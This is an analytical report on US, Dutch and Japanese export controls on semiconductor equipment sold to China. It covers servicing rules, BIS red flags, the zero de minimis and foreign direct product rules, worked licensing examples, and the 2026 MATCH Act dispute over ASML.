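The US persons control changed the most. When it took effect in October 2022, ASML told its American staff to stop supporting customers in China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted individual Americans working for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, provided no Chinese company held a majority stake in their employer. An American working for a Chinese repair firm still needed a licence. The bureau also made clear that "servicing" includes installation, and exempted work on listed machines at plants that make only older chips.

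BIS said it made the exemption because the control discouraged allied companies from employing Americans in work for which their own governments "maintain or may establish appropriate controls". But neither ally had controlled servicing labour in its 2023 order. The United States gave up one of its few controls over the work of allied engineers, hoping the allies would replace it with their own. It probably lost little in practice, since ASML could already send Dutch engineers instead of Americans.

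In December 2024 BIS approached servicing from another side. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) adds eight "red flags" to its guidance for exporters. A red flag is a warning sign that an exporter must resolve before going ahead, and two of the new ones concern machines already in China:

- **Red Flag 22** applies when a supplier is unsure whether an item had the licence it needed, from the United States or from another government. A supplier that services the item anyway risks breaking the American rule against acting with knowledge of a violation.
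- **Red Flag 23** applies when someone other than the supplier has altered a machine after export, for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence.

A fab might lawfully buy an older immersion machine to make 28-nanometre chips, and a local company might then fit parts that improve its overlay enough for 7-nanometre work. If the fab asks an American supplier to repair the machine, Red Flag 23 requires the supplier to find out what the machine is now used for. Red Flag 25 applies when a new customer asks for a service designed for a company that is now on the Entity List, the American list of organisations subject to special licence requirements. It targets fabs that continue operating under a new name.

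Red flags are weaker than a ban because they depend on what the supplier notices, and they bind a Dutch or Japanese company only where American law already covers the item or person involved. But Red Flag 22 makes a missing Dutch or Japanese licence a problem under American law too.

The same rule covers software keys, the codes that let a customer start or continue using a program or machine. A key now needs the same authorisation as the product it unlocks. If BIS puts a fab on the Entity List after the fab has bought its software, the supplier needs a licence to renew the key. BIS also created an exemption that lets a listed fab that makes only older chips buy less sensitive equipment. Only one organisation on the list qualified when the rule came out, and suppliers may not use the exemption to maintain controlled machines that the fab already owns.

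### The American requests of 2024

Washington also wanted the allies to impose their own restrictions on servicing. Reuters reported in March 2024 that Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, was asking them to stop servicing key components in some Chinese companies' machines, but not simpler parts that the companies could repair themselves. Estevez raised the matter in The Hague in April, and in June he returned to the Netherlands and then went to Japan.

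The Dutch responded through licensing. Bloomberg reported in August that the government planned to let some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China lapse at the end of the year. Prime Minister Dick Schoof said he would take ASML's economic interests into account. The September order on older immersion machines extended Dutch licensing to the parts and software specially designed for them. The government could then decide case by case how well a fab could maintain these machines, but it announced no general ban. ASML was still servicing machines in China in late 2026. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) lists an end to that work among the effects of the MATCH Act, a bill then before Congress.

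China openly pressed Japan not to tighten its controls. Chiang and Ke report that in spring 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, reminded his Japanese counterpart that the United States had once suppressed Japan's own chip industry, and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted sales and servicing, and that Toyota had privately told Japanese officials it feared losing access to Chinese minerals needed for cars. Japan announced no servicing ban in 2024. The reported threat is a plausible reason, though Japanese toolmakers' dependence on China would have been a sufficient reason without it.

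### Whether a servicing ban would work

The argument for a servicing ban is that it would affect machines delivered before export controls could block them. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued against a ban in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *ASML总裁急了* (2026), a self-published article on a Chinese news portal, he compared export controls to leaving someone in a desert without food, which would lead them to start a garden. He added that if ASML left, other companies' engineers would take over at once and ASML would lose its influence over the machines.

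ASML has an obvious interest here, since a ban on both sales and servicing would put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Fouquet's two predictions are also hard to reconcile, because if other engineers could replace ASML's straight away, Chinese fabs would have less need to develop their own machines. A ban would most likely hurt production for some years while replacement engineers learned the work, especially at fabs that rely on multi-patterning.

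It is unclear whether the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese toolmaking. In October 2026 Fouquet told reporters that Chinese lithography makers had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to 财新网's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, published by the Chinese state-run Global Times, that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the same week that the act would give them a push. *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) reports that analysts took a similar view in July, seeing no danger to ASML's dominance unless the United States stepped in.

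The argument is partly right, because a fab that can buy and maintain an ASML machine has little reason to risk production on an untried Chinese one. But Beijing has funded domestic toolmaking for years regardless, and Chinese toolmakers gained a good deal of their home market while allied servicing continued. A ban would increase Chinese fabs' motivation to buy domestic tools more than it would increase the state's motivation to fund them.

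The only partial trial of a servicing ban began in October 2022, when American toolmakers withdrew their staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash memory. YMTC kept producing, and by early 2025 TechInsights had found one of its chips with about 270 active layers, close to the best in the world. The trial is weak evidence about lithography, since no American company was involved in that part of the work and Dutch and Japanese engineers could still visit. But it suggests that withdrawal by one country's suppliers is not enough. A ban would need Japan to take part as well, because Nikon and Canon have the skills to repair some DUV machines.

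Of the objections to a servicing ban, the loss of information should worry Washington most. Engineers who visit a fab can see which machines it has moved or altered, and in 2023 BIS cited toolmakers' on-site staff in response to fears about resold equipment. A ban limited to advanced fabs would still allow visits to older plants but would end them at the advanced fabs, where the information is most useful.

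### What Chinese fabs have produced

In August 2023, a month after Japan's controls took effect, Huawei released a new phone. TechInsights took it apart and found that SMIC had made its main processor on a 7-nanometre process. SMIC had no EUV machine, so it must have used repeated exposures on DUV equipment it had acquired before the allied controls. In December 2025 TechInsights examined a later Huawei processor and found that SMIC had made it on a denser process, though still well short of the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, also sees a limit to what Chinese chipmakers can do with older machines.

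It is harder to establish how many advanced chips SMIC's machines can produce. Jeffrey Kessler, who succeeded Estevez at BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Neither figure is a direct measure of SMIC's capacity, because Huawei also had a stock of chips that TSMC had made for it through an intermediary, and a shortage of advanced memory limited how many finished products it could assemble.

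The House Select Committee on the CCP found in October 2025 that Chinese customers had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024. That was 66 per cent more than in 2022 and about 39 per cent of the five companies' sales. The committee did not allege that these sales broke the law, and it used them to argue for wider controls. The total is strong evidence that the controls did not stop China from expanding its chip industry, but it is much weaker evidence about advanced chips, because it has the same limits as the company figures.

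In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that the United States believed an EUV machine might be operating in China, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Gore-Langton. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any part specially designed for one. The machines weigh about 180 tonnes, are few in number and need constant servicing, so the company considers it nearly impossible for one to run without its knowledge. Unnamed American officials said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith but declined to share evidence. The Dutch foreign ministry said it enforced its restrictions "very strictly", according to NL Times' *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports ASML machine reached China* (2026).

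On the public evidence, ASML's denial is much more credible than the allegation. A diverted machine would have had to leave one of a few known customers, cross borders in many crates and work without ASML's engineers. EUV equipment in China could also have been built there. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

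## When American rules apply to Dutch and Japanese machines

When an ally's control list omitted a machine that the American list covered, Washington could ask the ally to add it or could apply American law to the machine. From late 2023 BIS combined the two approaches by requiring an American licence for certain foreign-made machines unless the exporting country controlled them itself. An ally that disliked American officials deciding its companies' sales could end the American licence requirement by adopting the control.

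### The zero de minimis rule

In autumn 2023 the clearest gap was over ASML's older immersion machines. The Dutch order covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, while the revised American list went up to 2.40. Two popular models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, fell between those limits. They apparently contained too little controlled American content to reach the de minimis rule's 25 per cent threshold.

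On 17 November 2023 BIS removed that threshold for lithography machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. Any amount of controlled American content now brought such a machine under the EAR if it would be used to develop or make advanced-node chips. In ASML's case, the American content may have been the light source, made by Cymer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*.

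The rule exempts machines first exported from a country that has them on its own control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it "does not need to impose additional controls" in that case. Japan qualified immediately because its July 2023 list covered immersion machines without an overlay test, as a footnote to the American rule records. Nikon's machines were therefore exempt, and in practice the rule affected only ASML.

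### One machine under four sets of rules

Suppose ASML sells an NXT:1980i to a Chinese factory that makes 7-nanometre logic chips, and that controlled American parts make up 10 per cent of the machine's value. The machine's resolution is 38 nanometres, well within the 45-nanometre limit that both governments use. Its overlay must be above 1.50 nanometres, because ASML took the Dutch threshold of 1.50 to cover only the NXT:2000i and later models. It must also be 2.40 nanometres or below, because ASML cited the zero de minimis rule when it explained why the 1980i had needed an American licence.

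| Period | American law | Dutch law | Who must license the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | 10 per cent is below the 25 per cent threshold | Not on the list | Neither government |
| 17 November 2023 to September 2024 | Any controlled content is enough | Not on the list | United States |
| September to December 2024 | Exception applies, since the Netherlands lists the machine | On the list | Netherlands |
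| Since December 2024 | Machine moves to entry 3B993; exception stays | On the list | Netherlands |

The result depends on the 10 per cent assumption. At 30 per cent, the machine would have exceeded the ordinary threshold, and the sale would have needed an American licence in every period, whatever the Dutch did.

For about ten months, Washington could veto a Dutch company's sale of a Dutch machine. The Netherlands ended this in September 2024 by adding the older models to its own control list. ASML said it would now apply to the Dutch government "rather than the U.S. government" for export licences for both models. It called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances. Its newer immersion machines already needed Dutch licences, so one government now handled licensing for the whole range.

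The Dutch requirement is also broader than the American one it replaced. The zero de minimis rule concerns only advanced chips, so until September 2024 ASML could send the same machine to a factory making 28-nanometre chips without any licence. The Dutch list applies to every export from the EU, whatever the buyer makes.

The exception requires a country to list the machine but lets that country decide each application, so the Netherlands did not have to promise to refuse any sale. Tom's Hardware noted that Dutch officials might in principle be more favourable to Chinese buyers, though it did not expect them to approve sales that Washington would have blocked. BIS gave up a veto in return for a listing, which suggests it either trusted the Dutch to refuse the important cases or had a private understanding with them.

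In December 2024 BIS moved these machines from entry 3B001 to a new entry, 3B993, along with several kinds of etching, deposition, annealing and cleaning equipment. It reasoned that they have legitimate uses in making older chips and do not warrant a licence requirement for the whole of China. The overlay limits, the zero de minimis rule and its exception stayed the same. The December text applies the de minimis rule only to machines for advanced logic chips, so it does not cover machines for a memory factory.

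### The two foreign direct product rules of December 2024

The zero de minimis rule covered one narrow class of lithography machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that Chinese organisations of concern were still buying other tools from outside the United States, and that these tools depended on American technology. On 2 December 2024 it issued two foreign direct product rules, which exporters had to follow from 31 December.

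The **destination rule** covers tools that BIS considers specific to advanced chips, such as ASML's newer immersion machines and many deposition and etching machines. It applies if the exporter knows the tool is going to China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, whoever the buyer is.

The **listed-entity rule** covers much more equipment, including the older immersion machines and ordinary tools for mature chips, but only in dealings with certain organisations. BIS marked these organisations with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List because it linked them to Chinese production of advanced chips. The rule applies if the exporter knows that such an organisation is a party to the sale in any role, or that the item will go into equipment that the organisation makes, buys or orders.

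Under either rule, a foreign tool can fall within American jurisdiction in three ways. Its maker may have used specified American technology or software to design or build it. The factory that built it may rely on equipment derived from such technology. Or the tool may contain a component that came from such a factory, which is by far the widest test. For example:

1. A Japanese company builds an etching machine with no American parts.
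2. The machine's control board contains a chip from a Taiwanese factory.
3. That factory uses an American deposition machine.
4. The chip therefore meets the test, and so does the etching machine that contains it.

Few toolmakers could trace every chip in a machine back to the equipment that produced it, so BIS added Red Flag 26 to its guidance. If a tool matches one of the listed descriptions and contains at least one chip, the exporter must treat it as probably covered and resolve the question before shipping. BIS says, based on supply-chain data, that American tools are so common in chip factories that any chip can be presumed to have been made with at least one. An exporter may try to prove otherwise. But because modern chipmaking tools all contain chips, the presumption in practice covers almost every tool on the two lists.

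Such a tool needs an American licence only if the destination or buyer is also covered and the exporter does not qualify for an exemption. BIS expected only about 75 additional licence applications a year from the whole package, which also included controls on advanced memory chips.

### The exempt countries

Supplement no. 4 to part 742 of the EAR lists 33 countries: all the EU members except Cyprus and Malta, plus Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It omits South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. An exporter in one of the 33 does not need an American licence under the destination rule, unless it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The listed-entity rule similarly exempts most shipments from these countries.

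A country outside the 33 can still qualify under the destination rule if it has "equivalent" controls, which means it must put the tool on its own control list and apply the same licensing policy as the United States. Companies can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether a country meets this test.

The named countries get easier terms than countries that rely on equivalent controls. BIS exempted them because they belong to groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and have the legal authority to control important tools, but it did not require them to use that authority. The Netherlands did not require licenses for wafer inspection machines until April 2025, four months after it received the exemption. A country that relies on equivalent controls would have to refuse the exports that the United States refuses. The Netherlands and Japan would probably not meet that standard under their published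 rules, since both decide Chinese applications case by case.

American companies had reason to complain, since an exempt Japanese competitor might sell a listed Chinese factory the same tool that they could not. BIS partly addressed this in its licensing policy. If a foreign tool that needs no American licence does the same job, BIS will consider the licence application case by case, unless the Chinese buyer's own entry on the list sets a stricter policy.

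### A Japanese tool shipped by two routes

Suppose a Japanese company can ship the same tool to China from its factory in Japan or from a branch in Malaysia, which is not one of the 33 countries. Suppose also that Malaysia has no equivalent controls.

| Tool and buyer | Shipped from Japan | Shipped from the Malaysian branch |
|---|---|---|
| Tool specific to advanced chips, any Chinese buyer | No American licence | American licence |
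| Tool in entry 3B993, Footnote 5 buyer | No American licence | American licence |
| Ordinary tool for older chips, Footnote 5 buyer | No American licence | No American licence, because the company is Japanese |

Shipments from Japan still need a Japanese licence if the tool is on Japan's list. BIS exempts them because Japan's government can control them. It covers shipments from Malaysia because a toolmaker could otherwise avoid both governments' controls by moving its warehouse. The machine is identical in both columns, so military risk cannot explain the different treatment.

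The last row shows that the company's nationality also matters. A Malaysian-owned company would need an American licence to ship the same ordinary tool from Malaysia to a Footnote 5 buyer.

The exemption is also narrower once a machine is in China. A Dutch or Japanese company needs an American licence to transfer a 3B993 machine from another user in China to a Footnote 5 factory, even though it could have shipped the machine there directly from the Netherlands or Japan without one. BIS does not treat delivery from a Chinese warehouse to the factory that originally ordered the machine as this kind of transfer.

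### The MATCH Act

The December 2024 rules let Washington increase the pressure quickly. BIS could remove the Netherlands and Japan from the list of 33 countries, and American law lets it make such changes without prior notice or public comment. Some members of Congress wanted to require such a step.

Republicans and Democrats introduced the MATCH Act in both chambers of Congress on 2 April 2026. According to IO+, the sponsors include John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, and Chuck Schumer, a leading Senate Democrat. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking countries 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China.

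Accounts differ on what happens if they do not. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act*, cites the Senate sponsors as saying that the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to the allied equipment. IO+ writes that BIS "could" do so. The sponsors' version is more plausible, because Commerce already has this power and a bill that merely permitted its use would change little.

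The bill would cover more DUV machines than the allies now restrict and would end servicing of machines already in China. ASML also could not make new deliveries there, IO+ reports. According to Quell, Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the company might be unable to do business in China at all.

The 150-day limit is short by past standards. After the January 2023 understanding, Japan took 177 days to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands took 217, although both had already agreed to act. The Netherlands later took only 120 days to follow the December 2024 American rule on inspection machines, but that only required adding entries to a list. To match American rules in full, both countries would probably need controls on end use and on their engineers' work, which might require new legislation.

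### The sponsors' case and ASML's reply

The bill's sponsors begin with China's use of DUV machines. IO+ reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, and that over 300 are thought to be running in Chinese factories. The machines help make Huawei's Ascend AI chips through repeated exposures. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that DUV lithography is the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control.

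Moolenaar also argues that the bill would serve Dutch interests. IO+ reports that he told a Dutch newspaper China would use the machines to develop its own toolmakers, which would eventually drive out ASML and its competitors. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues instead that the limits would speed up Chinese toolmaking. Critics of the bill add that a ban on new sales would not stop Chinese companies from taking apart and copying the machines they already have.

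ASML could also face conflicting laws, since continuing to service a machine under contract could break American rules and stopping could break Chinese ones. According to IO+, China issued decrees in 2026 that let it heavily penalise a foreign company for breaking a contract to obey another country's sanctions. Critics also expect Beijing to further limit exports of raw materials.

### The dispute over sovereignty

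The Dutch government objects most strongly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. In November 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson said that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and would put Europe at an unacceptable disadvantage. In *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, Stan (2026) also quotes him as saying, "We will not simply be told what to do."

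The principle would also rule out the zero de minimis rule of 2023. Stan notes that the Netherlands criticised American restrictions that year but still introduced its own controls and later tightened them several times. In 2024 the Dutch could remove the American requirement by listing two models, and could then decide each application themselves. Under the 2026 MATCH Act they would also have to adopt Washington's policy on sales and servicing, so taking over the licensing would no longer give them much choice.

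Critics of the bill also accuse Washington of a double standard. IO+ points to Nvidia, which the US government allowed to sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The deal weakens the claim that security alone drives American policy, though it does not show that DUV machines are safe to sell.

Sjoerdsma has tried to make the dispute a European one. He lobbied in Washington in June, and in November he said the cabinet was working closely with Brussels because the bill would affect chip industries across the EU. He was also discussing a common response with other European ministers. If the bill passes, he intends to ask the US administration not to enforce it. That request would have a better chance if the final text leaves Commerce some discretion.

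Most public debate has been about ASML, but Japan would face the same deadline. The lithography controls would be easier for Japan, since its control list already covers immersion machines without an overlay test. Restricting servicing would be harder, since Japan announced no ban when Washington asked for one in 2024, and Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron could all lose Chinese customers.

The MATCH Act was not yet law in late November 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year and often uses to pass other measures. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. On 27 November Stan reported that Congress was still negotiating whether to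 include the MATCH Act, with action on the defence bill expected in December. Sjoerdsma said that passage was not certain but that the Dutch cabinet was preparing for it.
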